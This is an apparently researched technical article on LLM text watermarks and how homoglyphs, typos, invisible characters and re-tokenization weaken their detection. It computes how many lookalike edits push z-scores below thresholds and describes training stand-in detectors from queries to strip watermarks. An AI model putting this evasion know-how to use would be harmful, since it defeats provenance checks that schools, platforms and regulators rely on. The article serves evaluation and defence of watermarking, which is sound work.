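# Character-level, homoglyph and tokenization attacks on LLM text watermarks

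## How a text watermark is scored from tokens

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, that a language model leaves in its choice of words. A detector program with the right secret key can test a passage for the pattern and calculate how unlikely it would be in text from any other source. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he proposed a scheme at OpenAI in 2022, probably the first for language models, and that the company's leadership declined to deploy it for fear of losing customers. The European Union's AI Act has since required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, and several of the largest providers now use watermarks to comply.

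These watermarks are vulnerable because the detector counts tokens, and a typo, a lookalike letter or an invisible character can change a sentence's tokens while leaving it readable.

### Tokens and green lists

A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each one has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 entries or more. A program called the tokenizer splits a string of characters into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. To write, a model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, and starts again with that token added to the text.

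Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, intervene just before the draw. Their scheme works as follows at each position:

1. A hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) turns the previous token into a number, the seed. A secret key can go into the same calculation, so that outsiders cannot repeat it.
2. The seed sets a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ of all tokens.
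3. The model adds a bonus, δ, to the raw score of every green token and then draws as usual.

The window, h, is the number of preceding tokens that go into the seed. Here h = 1, though according to the paper a longer window is possible.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If half the vocabulary is green and the model has a great many equally good continuations, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to about 88%. Where only one continuation makes sense, the bonus has almost no effect. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whether that token is green or red. The watermark is therefore concentrated where the model has high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probabilities widely over possible next tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether, which is easier to analyse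 but would sometimes forbid "Obama" in this example.

Anyone with the key and the tokenizer can check a passage for the watermark without the model or the prompt. For each token, they rebuild the green list that follows it and check whether the next token is on it. This takes little compute and works on an excerpt from a longer document.

### The z-score

A writer who knows nothing of the lists will still hit green tokens by luck, at a rate of about γ. The detector therefore measures the surplus over luck:

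z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where T is the number of tokens scored, G is the number of those tokens that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unwatermarked text would have γT green tokens on average, and the square root is the standard deviation of that count. The z-score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds that average.

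In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5, chance alone would produce an average of 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 160 tokens are green, z = 60 / 7.07, or roughly 8.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a detection threshold of z = 4, which is about 128 green tokens at this length. Unwatermarked text should exceed that threshold about 3 times in 100,000.

The figure of 160 is realistic for their setting. The researchers generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using news-like prompts and a bonus of 2. The average passage had 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically where the model was reciting a memorised human text and had few choices to make. When the researchers excluded the lowest-entropy quarter, the detector caught all of the remaining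 375.

For the same share of green tokens, a longer passage gets a higher score. If 80% of tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the formula reduces to z = 0.6√T. A passage of 50 tokens then scores about 4.2, barely over the threshold even before any editing, while one of 800 tokens scores about 17. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how providers can meet the marking duty, exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

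With h = 1, the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one chance assignment, and the false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 no longer holds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend scoring each repeated pair only once and leaving the repeats out of T, which makes T smaller than the length of the passage.

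### From characters back to tokens

The scoring formula takes tokens, but the detector receives a string of characters, such as an essay a teacher pastes in or a post a platform forwards. The string doesn't include the token IDs the model originally produced, so the detector has to run the tokenizer again, with no guarantee that the text will split as it did the first time.

Untouched text nearly always splits back into the tokens the model generated. Occasionally the model spells a word in two pieces that the tokenizer would keep whole, so the second split differs slightly from the first. Changing a character can also change the tokens. The word "library" is usually a single token, but "libarry" is probably not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from shorter pieces, each with its own number. Those pieces are green or red by chance because the model never chose them, and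 the last one supplies the wrong seed for the next token. This reduces the surplus of green tokens and lowers z.

Lookalike letters work the same way because a tokenizer never handles shapes. It handles codes. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it, and to the tokenizer these have no more in common than "a" and "q". Character edits fall into six kinds:

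| Character edit | What changes | Example | Can a reader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | A wrong or extra letter | "definately" for "definitely" | Yes |
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters trade places | "freind" for "friend" | Yes |
| Deletion | A letter drops out | "goverment" for "government" | Yes, though many miss it |
| Homoglyph | A lookalike with a different Unicode code replaces a letter | A Cyrillic "а" in "cat" | Rarely |
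| Invisible character | A character with no visible width enters the text | A zero-width space inside "garden" | No |
| Spacing change | The space between words or sentences changes | Two spaces after a full stop | Barely |

Unlike character edits, paraphrase and translation replace the model's words, and with them the choices that carried the watermark. A character edit leaves all the model's words readable to a human, but the detector can no longer recognize some of them.

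### Other schemes

Later watermarks keep the basic arrangement of a key, a token sequence and a count, and change how the key steers the model.

Unigram, the scheme in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, uses one fixed green list for every position. Preceding tokens are not used to seed the list, so altering a token does not change the list used to score the next one.

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, uses tournament sampling. The model draws a batch of candidate tokens from its ordinary probabilities, then scores computed from the key and the preceding tokens determine which candidates advance through knockout rounds. The detector recomputes the winning tokens' scores and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

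DIP ("distribution-preserving") shuffles the vocabulary using the key and the preceding tokens, then shifts probability towards one end of the shuffled order. Unbias also reweights the model's probabilities at each position, so that the changes average to zero over all possible keys. Both are designed to avoid the lasting bias towards certain tokens that the green-list bonus produces.

### Which models carry a watermark now

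Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Anthropic's longer explanation four days later, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text, in which the key and "a few words that come before" determine which of several suitable words the model writes. The seed therefore depends on preceding text, as in the green-list scheme, so Claude's watermark should be open to the same kind of damage. The z-scores above do not apply to it because its detector computes a different statistic.

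By early December 2026, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed nineteen models with text watermarks, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. The older models are included because, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, generative systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Six of the nineteen come with a warning that their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which control how randomly the model picks each token.

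Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SynthID for text in the Gemini app and website in May of that year. It was unclear for a long time whether text from the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) also carries the watermark. The best evidence is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* A staff member first answered that it does not, but after checking with the team corrected this to say that text from both the API and Google AI Studio does. A later staff reply added that Google publishes no activation dates for individual models and that forum answers are informational only. Aaronson's account also describes SynthID as present in all Gemini text models. API text therefore probably carries the watermark, but the thread does not provide a formal statement for any particular model.

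OpenAI, the last of the three, set out a phased approach to watermarking in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), posted on 5 October. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU was to carry the watermark, called textGrain, within weeks, and API customers anywhere could switch it on for select models. On unedited psychology passages, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The 200-token rate is well below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported at a far stricter false-positive rate. The models, texts and schemes all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better, but it suggests that a watermark in a commercial product may have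 much less margin before detection fails than the 200-token example above.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, OpenAI takes applications from researchers and expert bodies, and Google has no public tool for text from its hosted models. To measure how character edits affect detection, researchers without access have to run an open model with their own key.

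### Hidden characters and the removal tools of August 2026

People often use the word "watermark" for a different technique, in which someone inserts invisible characters into a text and a program later looks for them. These characters sit between the words, and deleting them removes the mark completely. Metadata, a third method, is a signed note attached to a file, such as the Content Credentials that Anthropic adds to images. Plain text pasted from a chat window cannot carry it.

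Anthropic's August announcement prompted a number of tools advertised as removing Claude's watermark. Many of them strip hidden characters and metadata, but Claude's text watermark consists of neither. Anthropic says that "nothing is added to the text and there are no hidden characters", and OpenAI says the same of textGrain. When one of these tools processes a passage of Claude's prose, the words and their order stay the same, so the tokenizer produces the same tokens and the detector computes the same score.

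A tool that strips invisible characters can even help the detector. If a passage has picked up these characters, by accident or because someone inserted them to defeat detection, removing them lets the words split into their original tokens again. Detector operators deliberately do the same during normalization.

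## Working out how much a changed character lowers the score

An edit that is still in the text when the detector runs destroys some of the watermark and usually increases the number of tokens. Both effects lower the z-score, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the drop.

### One edit, position by position

Take the words "the letter arrived", one token each, in a text with a window of h = 1. The model favoured tokens that were green after "the" and drew "letter". It then favoured tokens that were green after "letter" and drew "arrived". Now someone replaces a "t" in "letter" with a lookalike. The tokenizer now splits the word into "le", the lookalike and "ter". The detector now scores these positions:

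- "le", against the list that follows "the". The list is the same as before, but "le" is green only by luck.
- The lookalike, against the list that follows "le".
- "ter", against the list that follows the lookalike.
- "arrived", against the list that follows "ter". The token is the same as before, but its list is new.

The token after "arrived" keeps its old score, because its seed comes from "arrived" alone.

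*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit's attack range as the number of positions it affects. A word substitution has a range of h + 1 because it affects the new token and the next h tokens, whose seeds include it. A lookalike in the middle of a token has a range of about h + 3 because three fragments replace one token. Typos, deletions and inserted characters usually leave two fragments, so their range is usually h + 2.

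Some words split into many more tokens. "Lighthouse" is normally two tokens, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that it becomes nine when Cyrillic lookalikes replace two of its letters.

An edit can also change a word's tokens without changing the word itself. In another of their examples, someone replaces the line break between "life." and the name "Verrilius" with a space. Many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it, so the same name has different tokens at the start of a line and in the middle of one. The edit changes the name's tokens, which changes the seed for what comes next. The researchers expect this to be more useful for strengthening other attacks than on its own, since most tokens in ordinary text are not vulnerable to it.

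### What twenty edits cost

At h = 1, a lookalike does less than twice the damage of a word substitution, even though it affects four positions rather than two. In the example above, the detector loses two watermarked tokens, "letter" and "arrived". Replacing "letter" with "parcel" would lose the same two. The lookalike's other two positions are extra tokens that never carried a watermark.

The 200-token passage from the previous section had 160 green tokens, a surplus of 60 over the 100 expected by chance, for a z-score of 8.5. Suppose someone makes k edits, far enough apart that no two affect the same position, and each affected position then has a 50% chance of being green.

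Each edit removes two tokens that were green 80% of the time. Together they supplied 1.6 green tokens where chance would give 1, so the edit costs 0.6 of surplus. The new positions add none, however many there are. The surplus is therefore 60 − 0.6k for both kinds of edit, and only the length differs:

Word substitutions: z = (60 − 0.6k) / √(0.25 × 200)

Lookalikes, three fragments each: z = (60 − 0.6k) / √(0.25 × (200 + 2k))

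| 20 edits in a 200-token passage | Tokens | Green tokens expected | Surplus | z | Edits needed to bring z below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 200 | 160 | 60 | 8.5 | – |
| Word substitutions | 200 | 148 | 48 | 6.8 | 53 |
| Typos, two fragments each | 220 | 158 | 48 | 6.5 | 48 |
| Lookalikes, three fragments each | 240 | 168 | 48 | 6.2 | 44 |

The 20 lookalikes raise the green count from 160 to 168, but the score still falls by 2.3 points. It falls because chance alone would now give 120 green tokens, and because the standard deviation grows with the length, from 7.1 to 7.7. Under this model, all the extra harm from a character edit comes from dilution, because the added tokens contribute noise but no watermark. Dilution accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.3 points.

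A changed character lowers the score more when it splits a word into many more tokens. If 20 words each went from two tokens to nine, like "Lighthouse", the passage would grow to 340 tokens and its score would drop to about 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack range with an example that has a larger gap between word substitutions and lookalikes. They start with four tokens that all carry the watermark. A word substitution leaves two of four tokens watermarked and a lookalike leaves two of six, so the average score falls by a half and two-thirds respectively. But they score every affected position as zero, although about half would be green by chance. Counting those as green, the falls would be a quarter and a third. In the 200-token passage, treating every affected position as red would put z at about 4.0 after 20 word substitutions and 1.0 after 20 lookalikes, instead of 6.8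 and 6.2.

An editor would need to know the green lists to get close to that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate this with a 1,000-token text in which every token is green and an editor changes 200. With full knowledge of the lists, the editor can create at most 400 red tokens, and z is still about 6.3. Without it, the editor creates 200 on average, which leaves z at about 19.

The simple model has other assumptions that a detector operator should keep in mind:

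- The results are averages. When the expected z is exactly 4, roughly half of such passages are already below the threshold, and low-entropy passages get there sooner.
- The edits fall on green and red tokens alike. An editor with access to the detector can concentrate on green ones and needs fewer edits.
- Edits close together overlap, so each one costs less.
- A substituted word is always one token. Real synonyms sometimes take two or three, and then word substitutions dilute the text as well.

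Zhang and colleagues found that character edits usually had a higher removal rate than word substitutions at the same low edit rate, consistent with the direction of the calculated effect.

### Why short texts are more exposed

A 100-token passage with 80 green tokens starts at z = 6.0. Ten edits, the same 10% edit rate as above, lower the score to about 4.8 with word substitutions and 4.4 with lookalikes. The score fell more than it did for the shorter passage but ended up much further from the threshold.

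For an edit rate r and an original length T, the formulas above simplify to z = 0.6√T × (1 − 2r) for word substitutions, and to that value divided by √(1 + 2r) for lookalikes. At a 10% edit rate, word substitutions lower the score by 20% and lookalikes lower it by 27%. These proportions don't depend on length, but longer texts start with a larger margin.

| Original tokens | z before editing | z after 10% word substitutions | z after 10% lookalikes | Lookalikes needed to bring z below 4 |
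|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1 (2% of tokens) |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 13 (13%) |
| 200 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 44 (22%) |
| 800 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 278 (35%) |

A single lookalike character pushes a 50-token passage below the threshold on average, while an 800-token essay needs one in more than a third of its tokens.

These rates are shares of tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' news text, a token averages 5.18 characters, so changing one character in 10% of tokens changes only about 2% of the characters. A claim that a watermark "survives 10% editing" therefore means very different things depending on the unit counted.

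### Window length and seeding rules

With a longer window, each edit spoils more seeds. The detector loses h + 1 watermarked tokens per edit, and each one costs 0.3 of surplus in the running example. For 20 well-separated edits in the 200-token passage, that gives:

| Window (h) | Watermarked tokens lost per edit | z after word substitutions | z after lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | 1 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
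| 1 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this spread of damage to later tokens attack amplification, and they suggest keeping h at 2 or 3 to limit it. A window above 1 helps keep the watermark secret, because with a very short window an outsider who sees enough watermarked text can begin to work out which tokens are green after which others. Anthropic describes a seed taken from "a few words", which suggests that Claude's watermark has a window above 1. If so, each edit would affect more positions than in the h = 1 example.

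*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weakness of long windows to detect edits. Its scheme, Cocktail, puts two signals into the same text. One has a short window and shows where the text came from, and the other has a long window and reveals edits. Lengthening the second window from 40 to 200 characters raised the detection rate for tampered texts from 7% to 88%. This is good evidence that window length controls how far the damage from an edit spreads, though Cocktail's window covers characters of normalized text instead of tokens.

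A designer can use a longer window without amplifying the effect of each changed token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a seeding rule in which a token's colour depends on the token itself and one of the h tokens before it. The program hashes the candidate token with each of those h tokens and uses the pair with the lowest result. If someone later changes one of the h tokens, there is only a 1/h chance that it was in the chosen pair, so a substitution changes one list on average over the h positions that follow. In a text that started out all green, with half the vocabulary green, each substitution then adds one red token on average, however long the window.

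That count is slightly low, because the replacement token can also produce a new lowest hash. Including those cases gives 2h/(h + 1) changed lists, which is still below two for any h. A character edit changes somewhat more lists, because the fragments it creates also push older tokens out of the window.

Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, makes a more radical change by scoring bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens, so the detector never runs the tokenizer. If an edit replaces r bytes with s bytes, it affects at most max(r, s) + L positions, where L is the number of preceding bytes in the seed. With L = 1, replacing a one-byte Latin letter with a two-byte Cyrillic lookalike therefore affects at most three positions in a text of roughly a thousand bytes. This isn't directly comparable with four positions out of 200 tokens because, as Li points out,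 the bytes inside one token are not independent evidence. A larger L weakens the guarantee, much as a larger h weakens token schemes.

### What Unigram's proof counts as an edit

Unigram uses one fixed green list, so it corresponds to the h = 0 row of the table, and "arrived" would keep its colour after an edit to "letter". Dilution still lowers the score, however. In the running example, bringing a Unigram score below 4 takes 106 word substitutions but only 76 lookalikes.

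The fixed list also makes the outcome more variable. If the same lookalike appears 20 times as a separate token, it is green every time or red every time. The assumption that half of these tokens are green then holds on average across many keys, but not within a single text.

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proves a limit on how far the z-score can fall after a given number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. In Unigram, each edit can lower the green count by at most one and change the length by at most one. In the h = 1 scheme, an edit can disturb two adjacent pairs of tokens, so it can lower the green count by two. This is the basis for the claim that Unigram is twice as robust. Under these limits, an editor who always picks the most damaging replacement needs 32 substitutions to bring the 200-token passage's score below 4 with Unigram, and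 16 with h = 1.

The proof also covers character edits, but each one counts as the number of token edits it causes. A lookalike that turns one token into three counts as three edits, one replacement and two insertions. "Lighthouse" going from two tokens to nine counts as nine. So a vendor that cites the theorem as protection against, say, 30 edits has not promised that the watermark survives 30 changed letters. In the worst case, 15 lookalikes would bring the same Unigram passage's score below 4.

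### Mismatches in text that nobody edited

Even unedited text occasionally splits into different tokens when it is tokenized again. For example, the model may generate "no" and "body" as two tokens, but the tokenizer then encodes "nobody" as one.

Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, measured how often re-tokenizing a generated text gives different tokens from the ones the model produced. They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths. At 200 tokens, 33.6% of English texts from Llama 2 and 39.4% of Chinese texts from Qwen2.5 had at least one mismatch. At 400 tokens, the figures were 53.0% and 66.4%. But fewer than 0.5% of tokens were mismatched, so an affected 200-token text typically had only one or two mismatches.

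A statistical count barely registers this. Merging "no" and "body" in the 200-token example would lower the expected z from 8.5 to about 8.4.

A digital signature has no such tolerance, because the detector must recover every bit exactly. *Bileve* (2024) describes a watermark that writes signature bits into the tokens so that a detector can reveal tampering. When Feng and colleagues ran its official code with default settings, the signature check failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts. They were testing a rival to their own scheme, but their control was convincing, since the same check passed every time when they gave it the original token IDs instead of the text.

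The failure rate is higher than the mismatch rates Yan and Murawaki found, probably because the signature and the passage it signs together take up 556 tokens, and because the model often has to pick an unlikely token to carry the right bit.

*Look It Up* (2026) addresses a related problem in a watermark that stores one bit of a hidden codeword in each token. If re-splitting the text adds or removes one token, every later bit moves out of place. The generator therefore checks each new token and draws again if the text so far would split into a different number of tokens. Yan and Murawaki propose a lighter method for ordinary watermarks. The generator waits a few tokens, since many mismatches disappear as the text continues, and goes back only if one persists. Both methods work during generation, so they can't repair a split caused by a later character change.

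## Testing a watermark against character edits

The estimates above describe an average passage under simplifying assumptions. To test actual passages, researchers generate a few hundred with a watermark, edit them, run the detector again and count how many fall below the threshold. Published removal rates for character edits range from under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because teams set up their tests differently.

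### Choices that move the result

The edit rate can be a percentage of tokens or of characters. At an average of 5.18 characters per token, changing 5% of characters at random alters about 23% of tokens, and changing 10% alters about 42%.

The detection threshold matters just as much. The 100-token passage from the previous section, with lookalikes in 10 of its tokens, has an expected z-score of 4.4. If scores vary around that average as the binomial formula implies, about a third of such passages fall below a threshold of 4. Many benchmarks instead accept 1% false positives, which puts the threshold near 2.3, and only about one in a hundred of the same edited passages falls below that.

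Text length and the model's entropy matter too, since both set the margin with which a passage starts.

The test designer also chooses whether the editor can query the detector and how readable the edited text has to stay. The readability requirement matters because an editor who is allowed to ruin the text can remove any watermark.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, recommend testing several models, tasks and edit rates, and reporting both the full error curve and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Papers that introduce a new watermark often do less. *MorphMark* (2025) measures robustness by replacing 30% of words with synonyms, which lowers detection of the green-list scheme on OPT-1.3B from 99% to 81% at 1% false positives. This test provides little evidence about robustness to typos or lookalike characters. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025)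 tests typos in 5% of characters but reports the strength of the statistical evidence instead of the share of texts that escape detection.

### Removal rates without access to the detector

Zhang and colleagues presented the most detailed test of character edits on watermarks at NDSS, a security conference, in 2026. They generated news-like English text with two open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B, and watermarked it with five schemes. The green-list scheme used h = 1, a bonus of 2 and a green list of half the vocabulary, the same settings as the running example in the previous section. Most passages were about 100 tokens long.

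In the first set of tests, the editor knew nothing about the watermark and picked tokens at random. For word substitutions, software replaced each chosen token with a synonym. For character edits, it changed one character in each token, preferably near the middle. The detector used the thresholds that each scheme's designers supply.

| Scheme | Model | Words, 10% | Characters, 10% | Words, 50% | Characters, 50% |
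|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | OPT | 2% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| Green list | LLaMA | 14% | 23% | 97% | 98% |
| SynthID-Text | OPT | 7% | 14% | 96% | >99% |
| SynthID-Text | LLaMA | 11% | 18% | 97% | >99% |
| Unigram | OPT | 5% | 8% | 87% | 91% |
| Unigram | LLaMA | 6% | 16% | 54% | 83% |
| DIP | OPT | 59% | 66% | >99% | >99% |
| DIP | LLaMA | 72% | 82% | >99% | >99% |
| Unbias | OPT | 57% | 67% | >99% | >99% |
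| Unbias | LLaMA | 75% | 78% | 99% | >99% |

(The percentages are removal rates; the column headings give the kind of edit and the share of tokens edited.)

At a 10% edit rate, character edits removed more watermarks than word substitutions in all ten comparisons. The gap was widest for the green list on OPT. The difference matters little for DIP and Unbias, because word substitutions already removed more than half of their watermarks. At a 50% edit rate, nearly all the watermarks failed under either kind of edit, though Unigram was somewhat more resistant, as expected for a fixed green list.

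Zhang and colleagues also recorded how far the score dropped, which allows a check on the previous section's arithmetic. On green-list text at a 10% edit rate, character edits lowered the score 1.5 times as much as word substitutions on OPT and 1.2 times as much on LLaMA. The simple model predicts about 1.35 for lookalikes. For Unigram it predicts 1.8, and the measured ratios are 1.8 and 2.2. Dilution by extra tokens therefore seems to explain most of the difference between character edits and word substitutions.

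The SynthID-Text rows are the most relevant to Claude and Gemini, which use versions of that scheme. The comparison is still loose, because both test models are small and old, and the commercial detectors may use other settings and thresholds.

#### Five kinds of edit

On 100-token OPT passages, the researchers also tested typos, deletions, swaps, insertions (an invisible character or a space) and lookalikes separately. All five removed more watermarks as the edit rate rose. Lookalikes removed the most, and their lead was clearest at edit rates of 5% and 10%. This fits the fragment counts in the previous section. Readers also rarely notice lookalikes, so they are a particular concern for anyone running a detector.

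#### Longer passages and French

With 20% of tokens edited, removal rates for the green list and Unigram fell as passages grew from 50 to 200 tokens, as the z-score formula implies. Removal rates for SynthID-Text stayed flat or rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its detector, which adds up token scores and does not respond to length in the same way. If they are right, the weakness is in the detector's decision rule, and adjusting the threshold for length might recover some of the lost detections.

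A smaller test on French text from LLaMA shows how much length can matter:

| Scheme, French text | Tokens | Words, 10% | Characters, 10% | Words, 50% | Characters, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100 | 7% | 12% | 93% | 98% |
| Green list | 200 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 71% | 91% |
| SynthID-Text | 100 | 8% | 15% | 95% | 100% |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | 6% | 10% | 99% | 100% |

Doubling the passage length cut the green-list removal rate at a 10% edit rate from 12% to under 1%. The 22% figure for English should therefore be quoted with its passage length of about 100 tokens, which is half the length at which the EU's Code of Practice starts to expect a watermark. French also uses the Latin alphabet, so the result can't be assumed to hold for Chinese or Arabic, where both the tokenizer and the available lookalikes differ.

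### Fixed thresholds and the error curve

A removal rate is measured at a single detection threshold. The error curve covers every threshold by plotting the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches against the share of unwatermarked texts it wrongly flags. The area under the curve is the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

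Averaged over the five schemes and two models, the area was practically 1 before any editing. After editing it fell as follows:

| Edit rate | Word substitutions | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.989 | 0.983 |
| 30% | 0.856 | 0.824 |
| 50% | 0.729 | 0.686 |

The area under the ROC curve barely separates character edits from word substitutions, even when their removal rates differ widely. For the green list on OPT at 10%, character edits have a removal rate of 22% and an area of 0.9990, compared with 2% and 0.9997 for word substitutions.

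Both results are correct. Suppose an edit lowers a passage's z-score from 4.5 to 3.9. A detector with a threshold of 4 no longer flags the passage. But 3.9 is still higher than the scores of all but about 1 in 20,000 unwatermarked texts, so the area under the ROC curve hardly changes. The area also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose, at which the detector would flag a third of all human writing.

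An operator can use the area to judge whether a lower threshold would help. This is clearest for Unigram on OPT, where character edits in half of all tokens put 91% of passages below the threshold, but the area was still 0.96, so most of them could still be told apart from unwatermarked text. For SynthID-Text under the same conditions, the area was 0.55, so no threshold would separate the passages well from unwatermarked text.

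Lowering the threshold increases false positives. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays a year at z = 4 should expect to flag none of them in most years. With a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 a year.

### Paraphrase and the cost to readers

Zhang and colleagues conclude that character edits outperform both paraphrase and word substitution, but the comparison with paraphrase is uneven because they never tested it at a 10% edit rate. One paraphrasing model, DIPPER, changed the equivalent of 48% to 61% of tokens. The other, AuthorMist, had an edit rate of about 2.4, which exceeds 1 because it rewrote most words and made the text much longer.

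The fair comparison for DIPPER is with character edits at a 50% rate. Character edits usually had the higher removal rate, such as 99% against DIPPER's 77% for the green list on OPT. The exception is Unigram on LLaMA, where DIPPER removed 86% and character edits 83%. The edit rate is also a doubtful measure of the damage a paraphrase does to the text, because a sentence can still read well after every token has been changed, but not with typos in half its words.

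Fifteen people rated the results. Each scored 200 anonymized texts from 0 to 3 on grammar and coherence, correctness, and fluency. The average scores were:

| Text | Average rating out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Watermarked original | 2.63 |
| Paraphrase | 2.48 |
| Character edits | 2.24 |
| Word substitutions | 1.26 |

Readers rated texts with character edits far above those with word substitutions, but about 0.4 points below the originals on each of grammar, correctness and fluency. Word substitutions scored poorly partly because software replaced randomly chosen words, apparently with little regard for the sentence around them. A person choosing synonyms would do better. The raters were all aged between 20 and 35 and educated to master's or doctoral level. The study also does not link their scores to a particular edit rate, and readability could differ greatly between rates of 10% and 50%.

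Automatic measures are a poor substitute for human readers for judging character edits. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, so a word with one lookalike letter counts as a wrong word. At a 50% edit rate on OPT text, the BLEU scores for character edits (0.17) and word substitutions (0.16) were almost the same.

On LLaMA text, character edits raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, by about 54% at a 10% edit rate but by only about 47% at 50%. By this measure, the text with five times as many edits was more fluent. Perplexity also favors repetitive text, so Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *MARKMYWORDS*, had a language model grade the writing instead. But the grader also processes text as tokens, so a lookalike character that no human would notice may change its score.

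### What changes when the editor can query the detector

All the removal rates so far assume that the detector is private. In a second set of tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker a limited number of queries to the detector. They used the results to train a stand-in detector, which guided the choice of tokens to edit. The edit limit stayed at 10% of tokens in 100-token passages.

The average removal rate across the five schemes rose from 35% to 65% on OPT and from 43% to 66% on LLaMA. It rose most for the schemes that had been more robust. On OPT, the rate increased from 22% to 50% for the green list, from 14% to 42% for SynthID-Text and from 8% to 66% for Unigram.

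The best stand-ins needed about 50,000 queries, which counts as "limited" only because the editor can then reuse the stand-ins on any number of texts. With 5,000 queries, average removal on OPT fell to about 45%. When the researchers lifted the limit and ran the search directly against the real detector, removal reached 91% for the green list and 88% for SynthID-Text.

A public detector therefore weakens the watermark it checks, unless the operator restricts what people can learn from it. Piet and colleagues list some restrictions: answering only "watermarked" or "not", withholding the score, capping the number of queries, and looking for runs of closely related texts. The first two should make this approach less effective, because the stand-in learned from numerical scores, but how much less is an open question. Anthropic and OpenAI go further and restrict who may use their detectors.

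### Why earlier tests disagree

Three earlier tests included character edits on watermarked text. Piet and colleagues published theirs in 2023. Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, tested lookalikes only, and Liang and colleagues tested typos and misspellings along with ten other kinds of change. For the green-list scheme, the results look irreconcilable at first:

| Test | Watermarked text | Character edits | Threshold | Green-list result |
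|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Up to 1,024 tokens | Typos, misspellings | 2% false positives | Less damage than translation or paraphrase |
| Creo and Pudasaini | 200 tokens | Lookalikes in 5% of characters | Fixed score | Detection close to chance |
| Liang and colleagues | Text completions and paper summaries, three models | Typos, no stated rate | 1% false positives | 22% to 79% of texts still detected |
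| Zhang and colleagues | About 100 tokens | One character in 10% of tokens | Designers' threshold | 77% to 78% still detected |

Piet and colleagues assumed the attacker was a student who wants to save time, so they excluded technically demanding attacks, including any that query the detector. Nearly all their choices favour the watermark. Their texts were long essays, stories and news reports, their threshold was lenient, and their recommended settings used a bonus of 2.5 to 5, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 2. Under those conditions, a few typos leave the detection score well above the threshold. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 still removed at least half of the watermarks. They plotted the typo results without giving figures, so only the ranking is usable.

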